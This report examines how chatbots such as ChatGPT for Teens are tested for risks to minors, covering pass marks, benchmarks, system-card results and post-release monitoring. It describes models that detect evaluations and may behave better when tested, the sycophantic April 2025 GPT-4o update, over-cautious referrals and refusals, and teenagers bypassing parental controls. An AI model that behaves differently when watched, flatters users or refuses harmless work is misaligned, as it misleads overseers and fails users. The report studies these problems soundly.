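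Quiet Hours let a parent shut the app at night, and they worked unless the teenager changed the device's time zone. Study Hours, during which new chats are supposed to start in a tutoring mode, were weaker. ChatGPT added a short tag to the teenager's message, and if the teenager deleted it, ChatGPT completed every assignment in the tests. OpenAI told Fried that it had made Study Hours easy to leave on purpose, after consulting teenagers and education experts. That is defensible for homework, since a 17-year-old may have good reasons to want a direct answer, but a parent who sets Study Hours may well expect that the teenager can't leave them.

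Outside Study Hours, ChatGPT showed a new reminder suggesting the tutoring mode in 91% of tests. It still did the homework in all 80 attempts, up from about 80% of attempts before the launch, so on this measure it became slightly worse at what OpenAI had promoted most.

### What other companies have done

Google also offers two adapted versions of its adult chatbot, Gemini, one for children under 13 and another for teenagers. Common Sense Media's *Google's Gemini Platforms for Kids and Teens Pose Risks Despite Added Filters* (2025) rates both high risk, one level better than ChatGPT's current rating. The filters let through some unsuitable material about sex, drugs and mental health, and Gemini missed signs of serious illness. But Gemini clearly told children that it was a computer and not a friend, which ChatGPT for Teens often failed to do a year later. Google had also stopped Gemini from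 remembering children's conversations. This protected their privacy, but Common Sense Media thought it could lead to conflicting or unsafe advice.

Meta decided to suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters, and Character.AI withdrew open-ended chat for them. Both companies had earlier relied on safeguards but chose in the end to remove the hazard itself, at least for users they knew to be minors. Teenagers who valued those conversations lost them, and might look for a replacement from a less careful company.

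Anthropic's adults-only rule for Claude means the company does not have to design for 13-year-olds, but the rule protects children only as far as the company can enforce it. A child who gets in by giving a false age has no protections designed for teenagers.

The Youth AI Safety Institute wants OpenAI to adopt a similar rule for now, but the Institute's own testers registered as adults and went undetected for a week. If OpenAI excluded everyone who gave an age under 18, many honest teenagers would have a reason to lie, and those who did would go from imperfect protections to almost none. The Institute proposes treating every user as a minor until verification shows otherwise. Teenagers could then no longer avoid the rule just by giving a false age, but hundreds of millions of adults would have to prove theirs.

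### Would building it in have worked better?

ChatGPT for Teens adds safeguards to a chatbot that had already been released, and it fell short of what OpenAI promised. The audit doesn't show that safeguards work better when a company builds them in from the start, because it compares ChatGPT with an earlier version of itself and not with a chatbot designed for teenagers.

The mental health apps that phoned parents within 15 minutes come closest to such a comparison, but they are only weak evidence for building safeguards in. Those apps exist to deal with distress, so their makers can expect a larger share of users to be in crisis and can accept more false alarms. ChatGPT has over a billion weekly users, most of whom use it for other things. Gemini is a counterexample, since Google also started from an adult product and still got it to describe itself honestly to children.

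Several of the faults have little to do with when OpenAI added the safeguards. A break timer that restarts with every chat would be just as useless in a product designed for children from the start. OpenAI's staff could have found that fault, and the time-zone trick, in an afternoon with a test account. Even with ChatGPT already in use, OpenAI could have avoided these faults by testing the new features before launching them.

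The friendly tone is a better argument for starting early. OpenAI trained one model to be engaging to people of all ages, then tried to make it more reserved with some of them. A filter that blocks sexual messages can't easily remove warmth from thousands of ordinary replies. Removing it probably requires different training, which is easier to choose before a company has a popular product whose users like how it talks.

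A fair test would compare two versions of a chatbot, one trained for teenagers from the start and the other an adult model with rules and filters added. Clinicians would score both versions' replies to the same prompts without knowing which version had written each reply. OpenAI and Google have the models and staff to run the test, and no child would need to take part.

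## How a chatbot is tested for risks to minors before release

Adults can find many of the dangers a chatbot poses to children without exposing any child to it. They write messages in the role of an imaginary pupil, send them to the chatbot hundreds of times and judge the replies against standards they set beforehand. Testers mostly look for dangers that someone has already thought of, so their work begins before the chatbot exists.

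### Planning before there is a model

A company can start with a *child rights impact assessment*, in which it works out how its plans would affect each of the rights in the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, such as privacy, protection from harm and access to information. It should also consult children and publish what it decides to change. In 2021 the UN committee that oversees the convention urged governments to require businesses to do these assessments. An assessment can show conflicts between rights that a list of dangers would not show. For example, a chatbot tutor that refuses to discuss puberty keeps some unsuitable material from a 12-year-old, but also information she has a right to.

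The *Children & AI Design Code*, published in March 2025 by the British charity 5Rights Foundation, is a voluntary procedure with nine parts. They run from preparation, intentions and data, through development and deployment, to complaints and the system's retirement. The charity wants companies to give this work to people with "the correct skills and authority to act". The safety team at the homework company had the skills but not the authority, and managers overruled it to meet a contract date. The charity also says the code will not meaningfully hold back development, which is hard to believe in the case of a small company that has to assemble a team for it.

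In 2024, Nomisha Kurian, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, published a framework of 28 questions for developers, teachers and parents. She was concerned about an "empathy gap", meaning that a chatbot can sound caring without understanding the child. In one of her examples, from 2021, Amazon's voice assistant Alexa suggested that a ten-year-old touch a coin to the prongs of a half-inserted plug. Her questions include whether a chatbot can interpret the way children speak and whether it encourages them to seek help from a responsible adult.

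None of these methods produces a measurement, and an optimistic company could answer all 28 questions in its own favor. They are useful for deciding what to test.

### Writing the part of an imaginary pupil

Suppose the homework company has done this planning for a chatbot aimed at pupils aged 11 to 16, and expects some of them to confide in it. Its testers invent Leo to represent those pupils. He is 13, struggles with fractions and has fallen out with two friends. He is never in danger and never asks for anything forbidden. The company also needs personas in crisis, but most unhappy pupils are more like Leo, and a chatbot can treat them badly without writing anything a filter would block.

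The testers then write down how the chatbot should behave with him. OpenAI has done this for ChatGPT in its principles for users under 18, which include encouraging offline relationships and "neither condescending to them nor treating them as adults". Two people could read the same reply and disagree about whether it was condescending, so a test needs more specific rules. For pupils aged 13 to 15, the company decides that the chatbot should:

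- acknowledge that Leo is upset without declaring his friends to be in the wrong;
- suggest a particular person he could talk to, at the latest on the second evening he mentions the quarrel;
- never claim to have feelings or invite him to come back and talk about his friends;
- carry on helping with fractions.

With 11- and 12-year-olds it should suggest a parent the first time, and with 16-year-olds it can leave more to the pupil's judgement.

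Clinicians help to write Leo's messages, and the finished script has 40 of them spread over six evenings. In one, he asks about question 4 and adds that he has plenty of time, since nobody is meeting up this weekend. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes similar tests on self-harm and violence, in which the danger typically becomes clear only from the conversation as a whole.

A fixed script makes it easy to compare two versions of a chatbot, but Leo's next message is the same whether the chatbot has just suggested that he ring his grandmother or agreed that his friends are worthless. Testers can instead have a second AI model play Leo from a description of his character and respond to what the chatbot writes, which can lead to conversations nobody planned. But a model playing a 13-year-old may be more articulate and patient than a real one, so the clinicians should read some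 of its messages too.

Testers can't treat every danger like this. If they try to obtain sexual images of children, for instance, they may be committing a crime.

### Setting pass marks and running the test

Before anyone sees a reply, the company sets three pass marks. To pass, the chatbot must discourage Leo from talking to other people in at most 2% of conversations, suggest someone he could talk to in at least 95%, and refuse to help with his homework or send him to a crisis hotline in at most 5%. If managers chose the marks afterwards, they would be tempted to choose ones the chatbot had already met. The Youth AI Safety Institute also set its standard for crisis referrals in advance.

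The testers run the script on the product exactly as pupils will get it, with the same model version, written instructions, filters, memory and type of account. Changing only the instructions can alter the result. In March 2025 Shaun Khoo and colleagues published MinorBench, a set of 299 questions that a chatbot should not simply answer for a child. They tested six models on it with different written instructions and found that the models' safety varied substantially.

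Developers sometimes leave out part of the product on purpose when they test it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card for two models the company was adding to ChatGPT, explains that OpenAI runs its main tests of harmful content without the safeguards that surround the model. This shows whether the model behaves well by itself, but not what a pupil would see. OpenAI did run its safety tests at the models' lowest reasoning settings, in which they do the least work before answering, because most people use them that way.

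The company runs Leo's script 300 times because a chatbot chooses its words partly at random. If it goes wrong with Leo in 1 conversation in 20, a single run has a 95% chance of missing the fault. With 60 runs, the chance of missing it every time falls to about 5%.

### Scoring by experts and by a second model

The 300 conversations contain 12,000 replies. A clinician who spent 30 seconds on each reply would need 100 hours, and another 100 after every change to the chatbot. Most developers and researchers therefore have a second AI model do most of the scoring. They give it the written rules and a conversation, and it marks the conversation acceptable or unacceptable. OpenAI has published policies on teenagers that other developers can give to such a model, covering subjects such as romantic role-play, dangerous challenges and harmful body ideals.

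Automatic scoring can reward the wrong things. OpenAI noticed that longer answers on HealthBench, its test of medical answers, have more chances to include something on the marking list, so it now subtracts points for length. On the version for clinicians, an answer loses 1.47 points out of 100 for every 500 characters beyond the first 2,000. Similarly, a model that scores Leo's conversations might give higher scores to a chatbot that adds "talk to an adult" to every reply, even where the advice is irrelevant, such as in a reply about fractions.

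To check the scoring model, a clinician marks 100 of the same conversations without seeing its verdicts.

| | Model: acceptable | Model: unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician: acceptable | 85 | 5 |
| Clinician: unacceptable | 5 | 5 |

They agree on 90 conversations out of 100, which sounds good. But each of them called 90 acceptable and 10 unacceptable, and if they had handed out those verdicts at random, they would still have agreed on about 82, since 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

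κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Researchers often describe values between 0.41 and 0.60 as moderate. The bottom row is more worrying for the company, because the model accepted half of the conversations that the clinician thought unacceptable.

The testers read the ten conversations that the model and the clinician rated differently. In several, the chatbot had told Leo that he could always tell it anything. The model rated this as kind, but the clinician thought it encouraged him to depend on the chatbot. The testers add this example to the rules, and both raters rate a new sample.

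Clinicians also disagree about how to rate a chatbot's replies. OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts in 2025 to improve ChatGPT's replies to people in distress, and the clinicians who rated those replies agreed 71% to 77% of the time. With that much disagreement, a small improvement from one version to the next may depend on who rated the replies.

### When caution counts as a failure

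In the first run, the chatbot discourages Leo from talking to other people in 24 of 300 conversations, or 8%. The engineers rewrite its instructions so that it directs worried pupils to professional help. In the second run, it discourages him in only three conversations, but it gives him a crisis hotline in 60, or 20%, which is four times the limit.

Leo had said only that his friends went to the cinema without him. A real pupil who got a suicide hotline number in reply might think he had said something shameful, and later keep quiet about something serious. Testers have to count needless refusals and referrals as failures, because otherwise a chatbot that refused to discuss anything would get a perfect score.

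OpenAI also measures this, and its biology results show that the two aims can conflict. GPT-6 Sol, a model it released in September 2026, responded safely to 99.8% of the most dangerous requests in one test, up from 94.3% for its predecessor. But it handled only 96.4% of harmless requests without being overcautious, down from 98.9%. Harmless questions about biology are far more common than dangerous ones, so the small decline may affect more people than the improvement does.

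### Fixing, retesting and deciding

In their next attempt, the homework company's engineers replace the general instruction with examples of good replies, and they stop the chatbot from remembering personal matters from one evening to the next.

This version might work only for Leo, so the testers write new personas that the engineers haven't seen, including a girl whose best friend has moved away and a boy who writes in a mixture of English and Polish. In 600 conversations, the chatbot discourages the pupil from talking to others in 3 (0.5%), suggests someone to talk to in 585 (97.5%) and overreacts in 18 (3%). These rates meet all three marks.

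The testers give managers the results, the pass marks and a list of what they did not test. Managers can launch the chatbot, launch it for older pupils only, or wait. If the chatbot misses a pass mark and managers still want to launch it, a named person should write down why. The company also keeps the test scripts and runs them again before each update.

### How many tests are enough?

If a chatbot fails in a proportion *p* of conversations, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent conversations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers usually want to rule out any failure rate that would produce no failures less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 3,000 tests with no failures, the failure rate could therefore still be as high as about 1 in 1,000, or 1,000 failures in a million such conversations.

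The 3 rises to about 4.7 if there is one failure and 7.8 if there are three. With the company's 3 failures in 600 conversations, the true failure rate could be as high as 1.3%, which is still below its 2% limit. The second run also had three failures, but in only 300 conversations, so the true rate could have been as high as 2.6%.

The rule assumes that the tests are independent, and they often aren't. OpenAI tested dots, its agents that read a user's email and act on it, by sending them 16,600 malicious messages, none of which succeeded. If each message were an independent test, the attacks' success rate would be at most about 1 in 5,500. But the messages arrived in 100 runs of 166 each. If an agent's resistance varied mainly from run to run, there were effectively only 100 independent tests, and the limit would be 3 in 100 runs. Similarly, 3,000 conversations with Leo would show much more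 about how the chatbot treats him than about how it treats other pupils.

Testers can find rare failures with fewer test conversations by concentrating on the kinds most likely to go wrong. Suppose a chatbot fails in 1 conversation in 10,000, and every failure occurs among the 1% of conversations in which a pupil talks about being lonely. It then fails in 1 in 100 of those conversations, so testing about 300 of them would be as likely to reveal the fault as testing 30,000 chosen at random.

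### Benchmarks for children

A company that can't afford to write its own test can start with a *benchmark*, a published set of prompts and marking rules that anyone can use on any model. Most safety benchmarks were designed with adults in mind, but researchers have produced several for children since early 2025.

In *Safe-Child-LLM*, Jiao, Murali and colleagues (2025) tested eight families of models, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, with 200 prompts for two age groups, 7 to 12 and 13 to 17. They reported "critical safety deficiencies". They took their prompts from collections that other researchers had assembled to break chatbots' safeguards. Such prompts imitate a teenager trying to get forbidden answers well, but researchers could not use them to detect a chatbot that is slowly making a young user dependent on it.

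Xing, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *SproutBench*, cover a wider range of dangers, including emotional dependence and loss of privacy. They put 1,283 prompts to 47 models and divided childhood into three stages, ages 0 to 6, 7 to 12 and 13 to 18. Models that scored higher for interactivity tended to score lower for suitability to the child's age (a correlation of −0.48). This is a reason to score the two separately, because a company that tested only whether children liked its chatbot could choose a less suitable version, though the correlation doesn't prove that a lively style makes a chatbot less suitable. The scores for safety and for preventing risks had a correlation of 0.86, which suggests those two scales measure much the same thing.

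*The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026) examines how a chatbot's answers to children aged 7 to 11 change when the prompt indicates that the user is a child. The researchers wrote questions in ten categories and had a second model score the answers from 1 to 5, using criteria based on developmental psychology. Answers to questions that sounded like a child's scored 8.6% to 46.8% higher than answers to similar questions without that clue. Stating the child's age raised the scores by a further 9.9% to 30.4%.

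This is encouraging for the homework company, which can easily put its pupils' ages in the chatbot's instructions. It is less encouraging for the developer of a general-purpose chatbot, where the system has to infer which users are children. A tester who always states the persona's age will also get better answers than a child who never mentions her age.

Arif and colleagues also had a model play a child in longer conversations, and the quality of the answers fell by as much as 0.959 points, or almost a whole grade, during them. Safety also varied between languages and countries, so good results in English may not hold in other languages or countries.

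*Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026) addresses that problem in China. Its benchmark, QH-Bench, tests single messages and longer conversations separately, and the results show which subjects a model fails on and how the conversation led to the failure. Even the best of the 13 models tested, all of which anyone can download, gave some replies bad enough to receive negative scores. Generative AI helped write the scenarios, researchers reviewed them for plausibility, and another model scored the replies. The paper warns that the scores do not establish that a model is suitable for adolescents to use unsupervised.

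Tests of companion chatbots need to track the user's condition as well as the chatbot's behavior. For EmoAgent, published in April 2025, Jiahao Qiu and colleagues had a model play users with mental health problems who talked to popular characters. The simulated users answered clinical questionnaires before and after the conversations, and their condition worsened in more than 34.4% of the simulations. Nobody knows how closely a model's answers match what a real teenager would feel, so the figure can't be read as a rate of harm. Such figures could still help a developer compare two versions of a character.

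### Under-18 results in system cards

OpenAI published its first results specifically for users under 18 on 6 August 2026, less than two weeks before it launched ChatGPT for Teens. The results compare two new models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, with the model they replaced in ChatGPT. Scores in the table are percentages, and higher is better.

| Category | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
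|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.7 | 98.7 | 97.7 |
| Sexual content | 96.2 | 97.1 | 98.4 |
| Emotional reliance | 93.7 | 92.1 | 92.7 |
| Gore | 83.2 | 87.2 | 86.7 |
| Age-restricted goods and dangerous activities | 72.5 | 86.5 | 85.7 |
| Eating disorders | 63.5 | 80.8 | 81.0 |

OpenAI took the test cases from some of the hardest real conversations, so the scores are more useful for comparing subjects and models than for estimating how often ChatGPT fails. All three models scored lowest on eating disorders.

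OpenAI describes some of these changes as gains but also reports that none of the differences was statistically significant. It doesn't give the number of conversations alongside the scores. The rise from 63.5% to 80.8% on eating disorders would be significant with only about 50 conversations in each of two independent samples, so either that test was very small or OpenAI didn't mean its statement about significance to apply to it.

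The models score best on self-harm in this table, but in the same card OpenAI also reports on longer conversations in which a simulated user of no particular age tries to draw out bad replies. In those conversations, the share of acceptable messages about self-harm fell from 96.7% with the old model to 90.1% with GPT-5.6 Sol, a statistically significant decline. The share of unacceptable messages therefore tripled, from 3.3% to 9.9%. If unacceptable messages occurred at random, about 88% of conversations with 20 replies would contain at least one, up from 49%. They probably cluster in some conversations, which would make both figures lower.

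OpenAI released the model anyway. It said that experiments in live use had not shown an increase in undesirable replies, and that it would keep monitoring and look into why the two results differed. Releasing the model may have been right, since most real users are less determined than a simulated adversary. But OpenAI refers to a "safety bar" without giving a figure for it next to the scores, so outsiders can't tell whether 90.1% was above the bar or whether OpenAI accepted a failing score because of the live results.

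OpenAI reports that its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six under-18 categories, with the largest gains on eating disorders and age-restricted goods. It also improved in the simulated conversations. OpenAI had made safety for under-18s part of Astra's main round of behavioural training. The results are some evidence for building protections in earlier, though Astra was also more capable than its predecessor and differed from it in many other ways. OpenAI has kept the under-18 tests in later cards, including *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), both from October.

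Other developers' documents from 2025 were less specific about young users. Anthropic, whose users must be adults, tested whether Claude would help someone abuse or groom a child. It also reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that signalled a risk of suicide or self-harm, but in only 86% of difficult longer conversations. xAI published how often Grok 4 answered harmful requests in general, but gave no separate results for minors. Meta said experts had assessed Llama 4 for risks to children, but gave no scores. Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro had met the company's child safety thresholds, but published neither the thresholds nor the scores, so parents could not tell by how much the model had passed.

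## What testing before release cannot show

The final version of the homework company's chatbot met all its pass marks, but each test conversation simulated only a few evenings of use. A real pupil may use the chatbot for a whole school year, through several updates. If the company ran the same scripts more often, it would narrow the margin of error but learn nothing about the months and versions it had not tested.

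### Long conversations

In the month Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI, the company acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" in long ones. ChatGPT might give a suicidal user a hotline number at first but, many messages later, give an answer that its training was supposed to prevent.

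Many tests are too short to show how a model behaves in a long conversation. According to *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), benchmarks that go beyond a single message commonly stop after three to ten turns, where a turn is one message and its reply. In the paper's own, much longer tests, a model's safety on the first turn did not reliably predict how it behaved later.

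Length is only part of the problem. In *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026) kept the conversation at 21 turns and varied how the user revealed her troubles. In the conversation, a young person asks for everyday help, such as what to cook with pasta and an egg. Five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse appear either all in the last message or one at a time along the way. Mental health support workers decided how strongly a model should respond, and their expectations hardly changed when the signs were spread out. The table shows how often each model's last reply met their standard in June and July 2026.

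| Model | Signs in one message | Signs spread out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% |

The strict standard usually required more than a gentle suggestion to seek support. GPT-5.5 made at least that suggestion in 71% of the spread-out conversations, down from 100%. Grok did worse, failing to acknowledge the distress in 57% of its replies, up from 1%. The researchers tested the models without the instructions and filters used in consumer products, so people using the apps may get better replies.

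Chatbots can also stop recommending outside help after a user declines it. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots, each beginning with a disclosure of suicidal thoughts. The first reply recommended outside help in 99.7% of them, so a test that ended there would have found almost nothing wrong. The simulated user then declined up to ten times. On average, Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending help through 9.94 refusals and Claude Opus 5.5 through 0.01. Chatbots that stopped sooner more often presented themselves as the user's support.

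Nobody knows how persistent a chatbot should be in urging someone to get help, and repeating a hotline number ten times may not help much. Of the 8,818 replies that urged the user to get help after the user had refused, only 2% asked what was stopping them. The Claude models rarely repeated the advice but asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply. They had done best in the Oxford study by Peart and colleagues, so how careful a developer looks can depend on which test it publishes.

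OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported in May that safe replies in long conversations about suicide and self-harm had improved by 50%. It did not give the starting score, so the rise could have been from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. The previous autumn, OpenAI had said that GPT-5 was over 95% reliable in longer conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. A model that already replies safely 95% of the time can't improve by 50%, so the two figures must come from tests of very different difficulty. OpenAI's work in May also focused on acute danger, whereas none of the signs in the Oxford study amounted to a crisis by itself.

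Researchers found all these weaknesses with scripts, so developers could find them before release. They are reasons to run longer and more varied tests.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A company that tests thoroughly before launch still has to test every update. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT during the model's first year. One of them made ChatGPT so sycophantic that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually full account of how that update passed review.

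During training, a model learns to favour replies that score well on several *reward signals*, which might measure whether a reply is correct, safe or popular with users. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

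Suppose, for example, that the main signal gives a frank reply 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users' ratings give them 5 and 9. If the ratings count for a fifth of the total, the frank reply scores higher, by 7.4 to 6.6. If they count for two fifths, the flattering reply scores higher, by 7.2 to 6.8. The scores are equal when the ratings count for one third, and a developer who raised that weight gradually might see no warning before that point.

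OpenAI then tested the update offline, by putting stored questions to the model without involving users, and the results were generally good. So were the results of an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version and the company compared their reactions with other users'. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style and did not explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although it had been discussing the risk for some time. It released the update despite the testers' unease because the users who tried it had liked it.

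The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's written instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI afterwards added sycophancy tests to its release process. It said it would treat behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' judgement and user trials looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early, and promised to announce even subtle changes and list their known limitations.

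The new rules may have had some effect, since OpenAI later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over its behaviour. But in August 2026 the company released GPT-5.6 Sol, partly because its live experiments looked fine, even though the model had done significantly worse in simulated conversations about self-harm. The live experiments did at least count undesirable replies, which is a better measure than whether users liked the replies.

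The episode is weaker evidence against testing than it first appears, because the experts noticed something and a test for sycophancy would probably have identified it. The A/B test is more troubling because it involved real users and still gave a misleading result. People enjoy flattery, so a company that releases a product to learn from users' reactions may end up making it more flattering.

### Harms that take months

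A program can simulate a lonely pupil and send a chatbot a month's messages in an hour, but only studies of real people can show whether the chatbot gradually replaces their friends. The longest trials so far have lasted a few weeks. Peart and colleagues cite a three-week experiment with 1,364 American adults, in which those who used a deliberately sycophantic assistant became nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. That is a large shift in three weeks, but it doesn't show what would happen to their friendships over a year.

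A short trial can't detect harm that takes months to appear, however many people it recruits. Suppose that over a school year 10% of pupils without a chatbot drift away from their friends, compared with 12% of pupils with one, and that the difference appears only after the third month. A four-week trial would miss it even with a million pupils. A year-long trial would need about 3,800 pupils in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. By the time it ended, the company might have replaced the model several times, as OpenAI did with its updates to GPT-4o.

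Drug trials before approval can also miss side effects that are slow to appear. Merck began selling the painkiller Vioxx in 1999 and withdrew it in 2004, after a trial of about 2,600 people found more heart attacks and strokes in people taking it than in people taking a placebo. In Merck's analysis, the difference emerged only after 18 months of treatment. Drug regulators therefore continue to collect evidence after approval. Doctors and patients report suspected side effects, manufacturers must report serious ones to regulators, and researchers compare prescriptions with hospital records.

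This kind of monitoring can also be slow. A trial published in 2000 found more heart attacks with Vioxx than with another painkiller, but Merck argued that the other drug protected the heart. Millions of people took Vioxx in the years before the company withdrew it.

Chatbots would be harder to monitor than drugs in some ways. A pill's formula stays the same after approval, and a doctor usually knows who is taking it. A doctor who sees a withdrawn 13-year-old may not think to ask about a homework chatbot. On the other hand, the chatbot's maker has the exact words and time of every exchange, while no drug company has a comparable record of every dose taken. But the maker doesn't know what happens to the user afterwards. Schools and hospitals may know that a pupil has stopped attending or has hurt himself, but they can't see the conversations.

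### Models that recognise a test

Some recent models can detect when someone is testing them. If they behave better as a result, the test will overstate how well they behave in ordinary use.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined GPT-6 Astra before its release in September 2026. In the system card, OpenAI reports that the model expressed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of Apollo's samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same setting. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model in either direction. OpenAI later added a similar caution to the card, saying that not observing failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

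Anthropic has found the same trend. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites the company's report that awareness of a test appeared to influence a choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema reasonably objects that Anthropic did not estimate how much this changed the model's behaviour, or whether for better or worse.

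The size of the error could vary widely with the share of tests a chatbot detects. A chatbot might encourage dependence in 5% of the conversations it classifies as real and in none that it classifies as tests. Testers would measure a rate of 3% if it detected 40% of the tests, but only 0.5% if it detected 90%, and they might well approve it at that lower rate.

These findings come from audits of how models behave when they act for a user or a company, mostly checking for problems such as deception and sabotage. They don't show how often a chatbot recognises that an adult is posing as a 13-year-old. Testers can make their scripts harder to recognise as tests by basing them on real conversations, as OpenAI does in its tests for under-18s. But a company can collect real conversations with its product only after it has released some version of it.

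### Staged release, reporting and withdrawal

People draw different conclusions from these limits. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* calls testing before release necessary but not sufficient, and argues that governments should decide which advanced systems are too risky to build. AI companies more often argue for adding precautions after the tests, such as releasing a product to a few people first, collecting reports of harm, monitoring its use and withdrawing it if necessary.

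OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a limited release that worked. Monitored use inside the company revealed failures that tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access until it had written new tests and strengthened the safeguards. Staff could see those failures in records of the model's actions, but a teenager's growing dependence would have been harder to see.

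A small release also exposes too few people to reveal rare injuries. In the earlier example, a chatbot seriously injures 1 user in 100,000 each week. If the company gives it to 10,000 people for four weeks, it should expect 0.4 injuries and has about a 67% chance of seeing none. The small release still protects everyone who doesn't yet have the product, provided the company chooses the first users more carefully than Snap did for My AI.

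Incident reports could reveal rare injuries sooner by combining cases from many families and companies. So far the public has learned of the most serious cases largely through lawsuits. Sewell Setzer's mother sued eight months after his death, and Adam Raine's parents sued four months after his. Lawsuits also leave out families who never find the conversations or can't face a court case. A doctor can report a suspected side effect without proving that the drug caused it. A similar system for chatbots would let investigators look for patterns before anyone had established the cause.

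The April 2025 update is the best evidence that a company can withdraw a faulty version quickly. It was an easy case, because the fault was obvious to many users within days and OpenAI had a recent version to go back to. That earlier version was also GPT-4o, the model Adam Raine had been using. Withdrawing a model that people have grown attached to is harder, and the users most dependent on it are likely to resist most strongly. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users objected that the company brought the old model back for paying customers within days.

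### Monitoring private conversations

Monitoring has the most mixed record. A company that monitors conversations can find failures that testers did not anticipate, and may be able to help the person involved. But ChatGPT's alerts to parents were unreliable in the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests. One linked account produced only two alerts, although testers sent 541 messages that psychiatrists had judged serious enough to warrant crisis resources.

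Better monitoring would mean looking more closely at what people write in private. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* says that people review some flagged conversations, and that the company may ban users, refer cases to the police or, in some sensitive cases, contact others. In August 2025 OpenAI said it referred imminent threats to other people to the police, but not cases of self-harm, because conversations with ChatGPT are so private. This protects a teenager at risk of self-harm from an unexpected visit by armed officers, but it can also mean that nobody comes to help.

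In May 2026 OpenAI also described "safety summaries", short notes that carry signs of serious danger from one conversation to the next. They are meant to address a weakness in judging each conversation separately, since a request that looks harmless by itself may be alarming given what the user wrote the day before. OpenAI says it keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns. In its own evaluations the notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contain mistakes. A mistaken note about suicide could affect how ChatGPT responds to someone in later conversations.

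*AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026) points out that people expect privacy when they disclose suicidal thoughts, but preventing suicide often requires sharing that information. It also notes that current AI systems lack protections equivalent to HIPAA, the American law on the privacy of medical records. Before telling a school counsellor about self-harm, a pupil can ask who else will hear of it. If he tells a chatbot, who finds out may depend on a company policy he has never read.

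Monitoring may also discourage the disclosures it is meant to catch. Peart and colleagues cite an experiment in which people spoke to a virtual interviewer. Those who believed it was fully automated were less afraid to disclose things about themselves, and showed sadness more intensely, than those who believed they were talking to a person. A teenager who learns that a stranger or his father may read his messages might say less, or move to a chatbot that nobody monitors.

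How much privacy users lose depends on what the company wants to learn. It can estimate how often its chatbot gives dangerous replies by checking a random sample of conversations with names removed, although people often identify themselves in what they write. To help a particular pupil immediately, it has to know who the pupil is and tell someone. A company could sample conversations from all its users and identify individuals only in emergencies, under rules that it explains to pupils and parents before the first conversation.

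## The case for releasing early

If tests before release miss so much, a company might do better to release its product sooner and learn from the people who use it. Under this policy, which OpenAI calls *iterative deployment*, a company releases systems in steps and improves the safeguards along the way.

### Learning from real use

The policy goes back to February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs. The company feared that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explain in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that OpenAI released the smallest of four versions immediately and the largest, about 12 times the size, nine months later.

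Meanwhile, four outside institutions studied GPT-2. Cornell University, for example, examined how susceptible people were to machine-written disinformation, and a centre at the Middlebury Institute examined how terrorists might use the model. OpenAI's staff also watched public forums for signs of misuse. They found some discussion of it, mostly among people with little technical understanding, and almost no attempts to carry it out, though they could not see what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing.

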